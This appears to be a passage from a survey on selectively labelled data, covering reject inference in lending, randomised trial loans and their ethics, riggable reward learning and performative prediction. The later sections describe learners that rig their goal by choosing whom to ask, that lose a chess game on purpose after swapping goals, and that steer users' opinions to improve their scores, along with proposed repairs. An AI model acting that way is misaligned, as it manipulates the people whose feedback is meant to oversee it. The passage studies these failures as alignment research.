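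Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, looked for such a feature in data from a German bank. The bank had received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. It had recorded 13 characteristics of each applicant. Bücker and others had published an analysis of these data in 2013, using months at the current address as the shadow variable. They chose it because it had almost no connection with acceptance, but it also had almost none with repayment. It scored 0.33 on a test where the usual minimum for a useful predictor is 10.

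None of the other 12 characteristics was suitable. Of these, only the credit bureau score passed the test for predicting repayment, and the bank had used it in its decisions. Bücker argues that this had to happen, because a lender trying to pick people who will repay will use whatever predicts repayment. He found the same problem in 1.8 million applications to Lending Club, an American loan platform. The credit score affected the company's decisions about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment.

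Without a good shadow variable, researchers can learn very little from the data about how the bank chose. The 2013 analysis estimated that the odds of acceptance were about 939 times as high for someone who would repay as for someone with the same records who would default. Bücker's recalculation gives a range from 1.6 to about 630,000, which covers everything from a bank that could hardly tell good borrowers from bad to one that was almost never wrong. He doesn't claim the usual 95% reliability even for this range.

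He also tried assuming that, among existing customers with the same records, the bank was at most 1.65 times as likely to accept a good risk as a bad one. Nine features had seemed to predict repayment in a model fitted to accepted loans. Under this assumption, only one of them still had an effect in a clear direction, which was that being in the worst credit bureau class made repayment less likely.

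Observing more accepted loans wouldn't narrow the range of possible risk among refused applicants. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) derives exactly which levels of risk are compatible with a lender's records and an assumed limit on how much accepted and refused applicants differ. Suppose half of the accepted borrowers with certain features default, and the odds of default among similar refused applicants are assumed to be between half and twice as high. The refused group's default rate can then be anywhere from one third to two thirds.

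A lender can learn about refused applicants directly by approving some of them by lottery. The lender knows each person's chance of approval, and that chance doesn't depend on whether the person would repay. The resulting loans therefore show how the group behaves under those loan terms, even if loan officers noticed things about the applicants that they didn't record.

### When a model supplies its own labels

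In self-training, a model's predictions become labels for the next round. Suppose a model was trained on few people with irregular incomes and predicts a 95% chance of default for a group of them. Self-training labels them as defaults. In the next round, these labels are treated as confirmed defaults, so the new model predicts an even higher chance of default for people with irregular incomes, although nobody in the group has received a loan.

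If the lender uses these labels only for training, it can still discover the mistake by testing the model on real outcomes. If it also uses them for testing, the model scores higher for agreeing with its predecessor. Its score can then rise because the test records changed, which comes close to evaluator shaping even if nobody intended it. Kozodoi and colleagues' evaluation method carries some of this risk, since a lender can take the default probabilities from its current model. The method worked well in their tests, but they could check it against real outcomes from randomly approved loans.

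Invented outcomes can also become part of a learner's reward. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with online payment fraud, where a blocked payment leaves no record of whether it was fraudulent. A language model writes the reward for a system that decides which payments to block. Part of the reward comes from payments with known outcomes, and part comes from blocked payments, using existing fraud models' risk scores. The resulting system's precision, weighted by the money involved, was on average 6.83 percentage points higher than the production model's. But the paper warns that the rewards for blocked payments can carry over the old system's bias and shouldn't be treated as true labels.

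Simply retraining on accepted loans can also produce misleading scores. *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025) simulates this with real loan records from Taiwan, China and the United States. The simulated bank starts with a random sample of borrowers, then repeatedly lends to the applicants its model accepts and retrains on the results. The researchers know everyone's outcome, so they can compare the bank's model with one trained on all the data.

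*The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) tested several methods of reject inference in a retraining cycle. Accuracy rose but recall collapsed, so the models became worse at screening out people who would default. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants would default. A model that rejects 150 of them, along with 150 applicants who would repay, has 80% accuracy and 75% recall. If the retrained model rejects only 50 of the 200, along with 10 applicants who would repay, accuracy rises to 84% while recall falls to 25%.

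| | Defaulters refused | Repayers refused | Correct decisions | Share of defaulters caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 150 | 150 | 80% | 75% |
| Later model | 20 | 0 | 82% | 10% |

The later model makes more correct decisions overall because most people repay and it accepts nearly everyone. A bank that looks only at accuracy would prefer it, although it accepts 180 defaulters instead of 50. The misleading measure depends on the set-up. In the 2025 study, accuracy fell slightly while precision and recall improved, but recall in that study meant the share of good borrowers that the model recognised.

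### How many trial loans are enough?

In the later study, Scarone and Baeza-Yates also had the bank approve some of the applicants its model rejected. The model was most accurate without this exploration, but exploration helped it screen out defaulters. Approving 2% to 5% of rejected applicants was enough to reveal how serious the feedback problem was, at almost no cost to the bank.

This is plausible for a large lender. Monedo's data included 18,047 refused applications. A random 2% would be 361 loans, enough to estimate the whole group's default rate to within about five percentage points. With 5%, or 902 loans, the margin would be about three points. But the precision depends on the number of loans, not the percentage. A lender with 500 refusals would make only ten trial loans at 2%, too few to learn much. Finding out that a model is wrong also takes less data than fixing it. Monedo recorded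 2,409 features for each applicant, and 361 extra loan outcomes wouldn't be enough to learn how each feature relates to default.

Estimates of the cost of exploration are scarce. *JUBILEE* (2026) gives one for debt collection, a related business, using simulated populations of a million borrowers. When the collector used 8% of its actions to explore, its expected score fell by about 0.5%, or roughly $1.50 per decision. The study didn't calculate the effect on the cash eventually collected, and trying a randomly chosen collection method is less risky than lending to someone who may never repay.

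Choosing trial cases carefully can make each label more useful. Mansouri scores each hidden case by how uncertain its outcome is and how much that outcome would affect the estimate of a model's largest errors, divided by the cost of finding out. He tested this by hiding some of the labels on loans with known repayments. Recovering about 16% of the hidden labels, starting with the highest scores, removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% when the same share was recovered at random.

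This would be harder for a lender than it was in the experiment, where the labels already existed, because a lender has to create each label by making a loan. The lender also can't estimate the default rate of all refused applicants from a targeted sample unless it corrects for how it chose the sample. A plain lottery has an advantage for finding unexpected errors in the model, because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of where to look.

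### The South African experiment

The studies so far measure how trial loans affect the lender. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008), which reports an experiment in South Africa, also measures what happened to the applicants. The lender in the experiment suspected that its branches were too strict. The lender made small loans to working people, typically of about $127, or 40% of the borrower's monthly income. The standard loan lasted four months at an annual rate of 200%, so someone who borrowed 1,000 rand repaid 1,470.

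The experiment ran at eight branches in late 2004:

1. Loan officers assessed about 3,000 first-time applicants and approved 1,405 of them as usual.
2. They divided the rest into 705 clear refusals, for reasons such as suspected fraud or very heavy debts, and 787 marginal ones.
3. A computer told the officers to approve some of the marginal applicants, with a chance of one in two for those with better credit scores and one in four for the others. This selected 325 people and left 462 refused.
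4. Branch staff made the final decision. They approved only 53% of the selected applicants, partly because their pay depended on how well loans performed.

Karlan and Zinman compared everyone the computer had selected with everyone it hadn't, whether or not a loan followed. Comparing people who got loans with people who didn't would have meant comparing applicants the staff trusted with applicants they didn't. The comparison they used preserves the random assignment but understates the effect of a loan, because almost half of the selected group never got one. The effect on actual borrowers was about twice as large as the difference between the two groups.

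A survey firm interviewed 626 of the 787 applicants, or members of their households, six to twelve months later. People in the selected group were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job, and their households were 5.8 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month. They were also 7.4 points more likely to be above the poverty line, though the evidence for this was weaker. Since everyone had a job when they applied, Karlan and Zinman think the loans helped people keep working, perhaps by paying for transport or a car repair.

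The selected group's mental health, however, seemed worse. Stress was about 8% higher, and an index combining stress and depression was worse by 0.15 standard deviations. Neither result was conclusive, but the effect on the index was clearer for women. Averaged over all the outcomes in the survey, the selected group did slightly better, by 0.07 standard deviations. Credit records one and two years later showed no fall in credit scores, which is some evidence that the loans had not trapped people in debt.

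Karlan and Zinman estimate that the lender also benefited, making a profit of about $32 per marginal loan, although they call the exact figures speculative. The ordinary loans earned considerably more. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of the 172 marginal loans in full, compared with 76.4% of the ordinary loans.

The staff chose which of the selected people got money, so the 172 loans are another set of selective labels. The repayment figure shows how the most promising marginal applicants repaid, but it provides little evidence about the marginal applicants whom the staff refused a second time and none about the 705 clear refusals.

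### Who pays for the information?

Exploration usually worsens a learner's results at first, but the South African lender lost nothing by exploring, if the profit estimate is roughly right. It charged enough interest to make money on the marginal borrowers as a group, even though more than a quarter of them failed to repay in full. The 49 or so who failed faced the lender's normal collection methods, which included frequent phone calls, court summonses, wage deductions and reports to credit bureaus.

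The survey can't show how those 49 people fared. It compares the average selected applicant with the average refused one, and a small average gain can include serious harm to some people. Someone who defaulted on a trial loan may still have benefited if the money kept them in a job, or the loan may have added debt to an existing crisis.

Consent is another problem. The lender told none of the applicants that a computer had selected among their applications at random, and neither the interviewers nor the people they interviewed knew about the experiment. In the lender's defence, all the applicants had asked for a loan, and the experiment denied no one a loan that the normal rules would have given them. But the successful applicants had to decide whether to take on an expensive debt without knowing that the lender's rules had just classed them as poor risks. The lender did know this, and it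 had a reason to test whether its rules were too strict.

More borrowers are likely to default when a lender approves applicants entirely at random. At Monedo, about 1,300 of the 1,967 randomly approved loans went bad. The same number of ordinary loans would have produced about 770 bad ones, so the random approvals led to roughly 530 more borrowers falling seriously behind. Kozodoi and colleagues report the benefits in accuracy and profit, but not what happened to these borrowers. A lender that limits random approvals to marginal applicants will probably cause fewer defaults, but it will learn nothing about the other applicants it turns away.

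Refusing people also has costs, which are harder to see because a refused applicant who would have repaid never appears in the lender's results. The lender's judgment can even help cause the outcome it predicts. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* uses a rule in American credit scoring that counts several credit inquiries within 14 days as one. An inquiry just outside that period lowers the score by five points on average, even though the person's credit report is otherwise the same. Over the next two years, default rose by 3.2 percentage points among people with past credit problems and didn't change among people with clean records.

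A trial loan can similarly affect the label it produces. Someone who defaults at 200% interest might have repaid at 30%, so the label depends on the loan's terms as well as the borrower. If the lender attributes the default to the borrower alone, it may conclude that its refusals were right when the interest rate was the problem.

Trial lending is a form of exploration, but that doesn't make it harmless. The evidence that the South African trial was benign comes from the interviews and later credit records, and it may not apply elsewhere. Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, ran a similar lottery among marginal small-business borrowers in Manila, and the results didn't support the usual claim that such credit increases profits, business size and household spending. A lender that records only repayments can't tell whether its own trial is more like the one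 in South Africa or the one in Manila.

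## When does asking about a goal become choosing the goal?

A lender that makes trial loans already knows its goal, which is to lend to people who repay. Some learners also have to learn their goal from people. Designers build them this way because a good goal is hard to write down in advance, and learning it can avoid some of the reward gaming that a flawed rule allows. But if the learner pursues the goal while still learning it, people's answers affect its score, so it has a reason to influence those answers.

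*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names. Banking is the easier goal to do well at, so a child who adopts it gets a reward of 10, while a child who adopts medicine gets 1. Whether the child is learning a goal or choosing one depends on how the two parents' answers are related.

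### What a question can do to a belief

Suppose first that nobody can change the goal. The child's grandmother left a sealed letter naming the right career, and the child thinks there is a 60% chance that it names banking. Both parents have read the letter. The mother has a 90% chance of remembering it correctly and the father has a 60% chance, and the child can ask only one of them.

The mother will answer "banker" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If she does, Bayes's rule raises the child's belief in banking to 0.54/0.58, or 93%. If she answers "doctor", the belief falls to 0.06/0.42, or 14%. The father's answers have a smaller effect because he is less reliable.

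| | Chance of the answer "banker" | Belief in banking after "banker" | Belief in banking after "doctor" | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 58% | 93% | 14% | 60% |
| Ask the father | 52% | 69% | 50% | 60% |

The average belief is 60% in both rows, and this is no coincidence. For any goal G, question a and answer o,

Σₒ P(o | a) P(G | a, o) = P(G | a) = P(G).

The first equality holds for every question. The second holds only if asking the question doesn't change the goal, which is true here because the letter is already in its envelope. A child who wants to be a banker can therefore choose the more informative question, but no question makes banking more likely on average. Mathematicians call a belief a *martingale* when its expected next value equals its present value, as it does here.

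### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

Armstrong and colleagues define a history h as the complete record of what a learner did and observed, and a policy π as its rule for choosing actions. Each candidate goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to every complete history. The learning process ρ gives the probability of each goal after each history, P(R | h, ρ). For example, the child's process gives banking a probability of 1 after any history in which the parent answered "banker".

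A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts the learner can't alter. Let w be a possible world, including what each person in it would answer if asked. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule η links worlds to goals so that, for every goal and history,

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_w P(R | η, w) P(w | h).

The learner's questions can change P(w | h), its belief about which world it is in, but not P(R | η, w), the link between a world and its goal. The sealed letter works this way because learning the goal just means learning what it says.

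A process is *unriggable* if no policy can shift the goal on average. Let e(h) be the mixture of candidate goals after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, at every point in the learner's life, the expected mixture

Σ_h P(h | history so far, π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is *riggable*. When banking and medicine are the only candidates, riggable means that the child can raise the expected probability of one of them by choosing what to do.

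Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that the child couldn't shift the average belief about the letter. But some unriggable processes can be influenced.

### One child, three kinds of family

Now suppose there is no letter, and the goal is whatever the parent answers. There are four possible worlds, BB, BD, DB and DD, each named for the mother's answer followed by the father's. Armstrong and colleagues vary the child's *prior*, the probabilities the child gives these worlds before asking.

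If the parents always agree, BB and DD each have a probability of one half. A rule η can then assign banking as the goal in BB and medicine in DD. Asking either parent shows the child which world it is in, so the process is uninfluenceable.

If the parents' answers are independent, each world has a probability of one quarter. The chance of hearing "banker" is still 50% for either parent, so the process is unriggable. But in world BD, the child will become a banker after asking the mother and a doctor after asking the father, so the choice of which parent to ask decides the career.

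No rule η can reproduce this. A child who hears "banker" from the mother can't tell BB from BD, yet is certain that banking is the goal, so banking must be the goal in BD. A child who hears "doctor" from the father can't tell BD from DD, yet is certain that medicine is the goal, so medicine must be the goal in BD too. No rule can make both goals certain in BD, so the process is influenceable. The child's choice of parent affects which career becomes the goal in half of the possible worlds, but the child has no idea which choice leads to which career.

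Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother brings a reward of 10 and asking the father brings 1. The process is riggable, and Armstrong and colleagues say it isn't really learning, because the child chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask.

| What the child believes | Chance of banking after asking the mother | Chance of banking after asking the father | Type of process |
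|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Their answers are independent | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In every row, the child's rule is to ask one parent and obey. Someone who knew only that rule couldn't tell whether the child was learning or choosing.

### When the learner finds out more

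The process in the second row is unriggable only when P(BD) and P(DB) are equal. The chance of banking is P(BB) + P(BD) if the child asks the mother and P(BB) + P(DB) if the child asks the father, so the difference is P(BD) − P(DB). If P(BD) were 0.3 and P(DB) were 0.2, asking the mother would make banking 10 percentage points more likely and raise the expected reward by 0.9.

The blog post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains these ideas with little mathematics and argues that extra information will usually upset this balance. In its example, the parents' answers are independent, and the child finds the father's diary, which shows how he would answer. If he would answer "banker", the child asks him. If he would answer "doctor", the child asks the mother, who might still answer "banker". The chance of banking rises from 50% to 75%, and the expected reward from 5.5 to 7.75,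 although the parents haven't changed.

If the parents always agree, the diary does no such damage, because the child learns the goal early but can't alter it. The post concludes that if a process stays unriggable whatever true information the learner receives, it must be uninfluenceable. This matters for any learner that keeps improving, because its ignorance about its evaluators may be all that stops it from rigging their answers, and that ignorance shrinks as it learns.

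Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected goal after every history, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. The learner therefore behaves in the same way under both. The counterpart's goals can be very strange, though. For the independent parents, one version uses these:

- in BB, 1.5 times the banking reward minus 0.5 times the medical reward, which is 14.5
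- in DD, 1.5 times the medical reward minus 0.5 times the banking reward, which is −3.5
- in BD and DB, half of each reward, which is 5.5.

If the mother answers "banker", the world is BB or BD, and the average of 14.5 and 5.5 is 10, the ordinary banking reward, although neither parent recommended a career worth 14.5. The theorem shows only that the two kinds of process are equivalent in their expected values, not that an unriggable learner discovers what somebody wanted.

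### Losing at chess on purpose

An unriggable process can fail even when there is no diary. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play in a game of chess. On heads, it plays white and its goal is for white to win; on tails, it plays black and its goal is for black to win. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that swaps the two goals but not the sides.

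Each goal has a probability of one half whether or not the agent presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that presses it will always want its opponent to win. Against an equal opponent, the agent might win half of its games by trying to win, but it can lose nearly all of them on purpose, so it presses the switch and plays badly.

The agent has changed which goal goes with which side of the coin without changing the average. Unriggability doesn't prevent this, because it restricts only the expected mixture of goals. An uninfluenceable process would, because the coin alone would determine the goal.

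### Doing worse by every goal

Riggable processes have another problem. Suppose the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", but asking the mother now lowers the child's reward by 1, whatever the goal.

| | Reward if the goal is banking | Reward if the goal is medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Under either goal, asking the father earns the child one more unit of reward than asking the mother. The child asks the mother anyway, because her answer makes banking, the easier goal, the child's goal and brings a reward of 9, while the father's answer makes medicine the goal and brings 1.

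Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy sacrifices reward with certainty if another policy is sure to bring a higher reward under every candidate goal. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. Intuitively, the learner can't shift the mixture of goals, so an option that is sure to be worse under each goal is also worse under the mixture.

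They also prove that for every riggable process, one can reassign reward functions to the candidate goals, keeping mixtures of goals intact, so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Whether a particular riggable learner loses reward depends on its reward functions. Without the extra penalty, for example, the child loses nothing by asking the mother.

### Three mistakes on a small grid

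Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example in a simulation with 12 squares. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point, the mother two squares east, the money one square north and a stethoscope one square south. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 if the goal is banking, reaching the stethoscope gives 1 if the goal is medicine, and every move subtracts 0.1. The agent learns its goal from the first parent it visits. Until then, the learning process assigns the two goals equal probability, even if the agent can predict what both parents would answer.

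The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct. They compared this standard agent with a repaired one whose goal is always the career the mother would name. Both used Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The researchers ran each set-up 1,000 times.

| The parents | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own goal | Its score by the mother's answer | Repaired agent's score |
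|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother would answer "banker", the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would answer "doctor" | Avoids both and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Visits the father, then obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree | Visits the father, then obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent visits the mother to ask a question whose answer it can already predict, so the visit has an expected information gain of zero bits. It spends four extra moves on the visit because banking doesn't become its goal until she answers. The repaired agent goes straight to the money.

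In the second row, the agent avoids asking the father, because visiting him would make medicine its goal and leave it with 0.7. If it asks nobody, the process still gives banking a 50% chance, so taking the money is worth 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move). According to the mother's answer, the money is worth nothing and the agent has only wasted a move.

In the third row, the agent asks the father because he is nearer. His answer matches the mother's half the time, and in those cases the agent averages 5.2. When the answers differ, the agent gets −0.3 for its three moves, so its overall average is 2.45.

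The standard agent's own score is higher than the repaired agent's in the second and third rows, so a designer who compared these scores would pick the wrong agent, and by a wide margin in the second row. The grid is small enough to work out these results by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how common such mistakes are in larger systems. It does show that they don't require a sophisticated learner, since an ordinary algorithm found all three policies by trial and error.

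### The envelope

The repaired agent relies on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in other circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope containing a description of the agent's goal.

Suppose an agent's goal is described on a note in an envelope. If someone wrote the note an hour ago, the agent can learn the goal but can't change it. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own note and put it inside, so the process is riggable. Designers can prevent this by defining the goal as whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but that note isn't evidence of what someone would have written without the agent.

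The same method can make any goal-learning process uninfluenceable. The designer chooses a default policy π₀ and defines

P(R | η, w) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, w) P(R | h, ρ).

For each world, this means working out which histories the default policy would have produced and which goals the original process would have learned from them. The formula doesn't include the agent's real actions. On the grid, the default was to walk east to the mother, so the goal is banking in BB and BD, and medicine in DB and DD. The father's answer matters only as evidence about the mother's, so if the two answers are independent, it doesn't matter.

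This lets the designer choose the goal instead of the agent. If the default had been to visit the father, the repaired agent in world BD would have become a doctor. The mathematics guarantees that the agent can't rig the result, but it doesn't show that visiting the mother is a better default than visiting the father.

The agent also has to predict the feedback people would have given if it had followed the default policy. Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, point out that it can learn to do this if the causes of people's feedback are stable and work the same way whether or not the agent follows the default. They also note that such an agent may ignore a real correction if people wouldn't have made it under the default policy. Suppose the child becomes a banker on the mother's advice and is miserable, and the mother suggests medicine instead. If the default was to ask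 her once and stop, her new advice doesn't count.

Armstrong and colleagues describe another repair, which adds a compensating reward after each answer so that the average goal stays the same as under the default policy. Suppose the mother always answers "banker", the father is equally likely to answer "banker" or "doctor", and the default is to ask the mother. Banking must remain the average goal even if the child asks the father. If he answers "doctor", the repaired goal is half banking and half medicine. If he answers "banker", it is 1.5 times banking minus 0.5 times medicine, which penalises success as a doctor. This makes the process unriggable, but the child may end up with a goal that no parent recommended.

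### Information and control in a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues draw a similar distinction in *Agent Incentives* (2021), using *causal influence diagrams*. Arrows in these diagrams run from causes to effects, and special symbols mark the learner's decision and its reward. A variable has *value of information* if the learner could get more reward by observing it before deciding. The learner has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it can affect its reward by changing that variable.

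The sealed letter shows how much the value of learning a goal can differ from the value of choosing it. Suppose the child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if the letter names banking, 1 for becoming a doctor if it names medicine, and nothing if the career doesn't match the letter. If there is a 60% chance that the letter names banking and a 40% chance that it names medicine, a child who can't read it should choose banking, for an expected reward of 6. A child who reads it before choosing can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, a gain of 0.4 from information. A child who can rewrite it to name banking gets 10, which is 4 more than the child who can't read it.

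The mother is right 90% of the time, but asking her has no value here because her answer never changes the decision. Even after she answers "doctor", banking has an expected reward of 1.43 and medicine only 0.86. A child who wants the reward therefore has a strong incentive to change the goal rather than learn it.

Formally, let U be the reward, d a possible decision and X the variable. U with X_d is the reward the learner would get if X took the value that d would give it, while everything else stayed as it is under the learner's actual decision. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d makes

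E[U with X_d | what the learner observes] ≠ E[U | what the learner observes].

This leaves out the decision's other effects on the reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. No such chain runs from the child's question through the letter, but one runs from the choice of parent through the goal when the parents might disagree.

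Adding a single ability can create such a chain. *rigging is a form of wireheading*, another blog post, describes a forum bot that gets a reward for admitting users who know a password. If the bot can only ask users for the password, it learns whether they know it. If it can send any message, it can tell everyone the password and then let them in. One reader replied that knowing the password was always a poor measure of who has permission to enter. If so, the standard was already flawed, and the new ability let the bot exploit the flaw.

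For a recommender system, the chain starts with the posts it displays, which affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect the user's clicks. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest removing this chain by training a separate model to predict what the user would have clicked with their original opinions, and rewarding the system for those predicted clicks. This resembles the envelope repair, since the system can still change the user's opinions but gets no extra reward for doing so.

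A diagram can rule out a control incentive, but it can't show that one exists or how strong it is. The same diagram fits a child whose parents are independent and a child who knows that her parents disagree. In both cases the choice of parent affects the goal, but only the second child can expect to gain from that choice. Distinguishing the two cases requires probabilities as well as the diagram.

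### Whose prior, and whose goal?

Those probabilities come from the learner's own beliefs or from beliefs a designer has given it. The blog post *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* shows how much depends on these beliefs. It responds to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's discussion of *assistance games*, in which a machine tries to help a person without knowing the person's fixed goal. Shah argued that a machine with the best policy for such a game can't rig its learning relative to the game's prior, because its average belief about a fixed goal can't change.

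The post's author agreed that this holds if the machine can't influence the goal, but warned that a riggable process can look just the same. In the author's example, a machine starts out unsure whether it should give people cake or death, and updates on what its programmer says. If death is easier to provide, the machine has a reason to trick or bribe the programmer into saying "death". The machine has a prior and updates it, but the programmer's words determine the goal instead of providing evidence about it. Shah replied that a bad prior or update rule can lead to bad behaviour, but he wouldn't expect it to do so through rigging. The two seem to disagree more about what to call the problem than about the mathematics.

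Their exchange also shows why an observer can't identify rigging from behaviour alone. A machine that rigs its goal between cake and death acts exactly like one with the single fixed goal "provide whichever of the two the programmer names". That goal is terrible, but goals of the same form can be sensible. In the post's example of medical consent, a machine may operate only if the patient agrees. Suppose a surgeon knows that a patient will agree and asks anyway. The question provides no information and takes time, like the agent's visit to the mother on the grid. But the surgeon is right to ask, because the patient's consent is part of what makes the operation acceptable. Whether the agent on the grid made a mistake therefore depends on whether the mother's answer is evidence about the right career or permission to pursue it.

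An uninfluenceable process can still learn the wrong thing. A child who becomes a banker whatever anyone says has an uninfluenceable goal. So does a child who does the opposite of what the mother would have advised. The definition rules out learners that influence their own goal, but somebody still has to decide which facts should determine the goal.

Sometimes there may be no single correct goal to find. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose preferences change over time, partly because of the AI system itself. In one example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories that will turn him into a believer. Bob now wants the system never to show him such material, but as a believer he would want it always to. No policy is best by both sets of preferences. The mathematics doesn't determine which set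 should count. Bob's original preferences seem the obvious choice in this story, but the paper gives a different story with exactly the same numbers in which the influence can look desirable.

One response is to have the system serve the preferences Bob would have had without it, much as the envelope repair does. This rules out improving on those preferences, which may be the main purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. The system may also still change people's preferences. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his present ambition will encourage him to write, and he will come to wish that it hadn't. It changes his preferences as a side effect, even though its goal is fixed and it gains nothing from the change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find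 that each either risks encouraging undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many settings.

The most practical difficulty is that people like to be able to change their minds. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. People decide whether to revise a rule partly by looking at what the learner has done, and the learner affects what they see. To avoid this, designers would have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

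The lender that renews overdue loans is in this position if its head office can redefine default. Suppose head office has a 30% chance of tightening the definition if the lender reports its renewals, and a 10% chance if the lender hides them. Hiding them then makes a stricter standard 20 percentage points less likely. Head office could remove that influence by promising never to change the definition, but then it couldn't correct a bad one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and revise. For the lender, that would mean bringing the two percentages closer together without reducing both to zero.

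## When does a predictor do better by changing people?

A system that learns its goal from people has an incentive to influence their answers. A system that only has to predict correctly may have a similar incentive, because people act on predictions, and this can change what happens. For example, a video site shows a video to users who it predicts will like it, and some of them watch only because it is on their screen. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear, so many drivers may take it that it becomes congested.

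Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. If the outcome changes smoothly as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal for at least one forecast, because the outcome can't be below 0% when the forecast is 0% or above 100% when the forecast is 100%.

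Performative prediction applies this idea to machine learning models. D from earlier is called the *distribution map*, and J(φ, θ) is the error of model θ on D(φ), the population that results from using model φ. When θ itself is in use, its error is J(θ, θ), called its *performative risk*.

### Learning and steering

Suppose a site now uses model φ and is considering model θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add and subtract θ's error on the present users:

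J(θ, θ) = J(φ, θ) + [J(θ, θ) − J(φ, θ)].

The first term measures θ's error in predicting people as they are now, and a site reduces it by *learning*. The term in brackets measures how much the error changes because θ changes the population. *Steering* makes this term negative by changing people so that they are easier to predict.

Suppose θ predicts that every user will click genre A, so the site shows everyone genre A. This prediction is wrong for 40% of today's users. If showing genre A changes tastes so that the prediction is wrong for only 10%, the learning term is 0.40 and the steering term is −0.30. Another model uses each person's history, is wrong 25% of the time, and does not change tastes.

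| Model | Learning term | Steering term | Error once in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre A for everyone | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| Each user's own history | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

If the site compares only the errors in the last column, it will choose genre A for everyone, even though that model predicts the site's current users less accurately.

The steering term doesn't show how the population changed. Suppose the site has 1,000 users, of whom 600 click genre A and 400 don't. If 333 of the 400 get bored and leave, the model is wrong about 67 of the remaining 667 users, which is again 10%, even though nobody's tastes have changed. Krueger and colleagues describe a similar effect at a media outlet whose inflammatory stories attract people with extreme views and drive away moderates. The outlet's recommender may register this change in audience as better performance.

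The split also depends on when someone calculates it. A year later, the genre A model is in use, so it replaces φ in the formula. Its learning term is now 0.10 and its steering term is zero. An auditor at that point will find an accurate model and no steering, unless the site kept a record of what users were like before.

### Why retraining doesn't aim to steer

A model s is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower error on the population that results from using s, so that J(s, s) ≤ J(s, θ) for every θ. A model o is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error once in use, so that J(o, o) ≤ J(θ, θ) for every θ. A stable model can be very different from an optimal one.

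Suppose the site's model is now a single number θ, the predicted probability that a user will click genre A. The higher θ is, the more the site promotes the genre, and the share of users who click it is

p = 0.1 + 0.8θ.

The error is the average of (θ − y)², where y is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. For a given p, this equals θ² − 2θp + p.

If the site starts with a forecast of 0.6, 58% of users click. Retraining on their clicks gives a forecast of 0.58, after which 56.4% click. Each round moves the forecast a fifth of the way to 0.5, the stable point, where exactly half the users click. That forecast is correct on average, but its error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast from 0 to 1. With a forecast of 1, 90% of users click and the error is only 0.10. A forecast of 0 has the same error because only 10% then click. The optimal models push nearly everyone towards genre A or nearly everyone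 away from it.

The slope of the error at 0.6 shows why retraining goes the other way. It has two parts:

- With users held fixed, the slope is 2(θ − p) = 0.04, so a slightly lower forecast would fit them better.
- The effect of the forecast on users adds 0.8(1 − 2θ) = −0.16, so a higher forecast would make them easier to predict.

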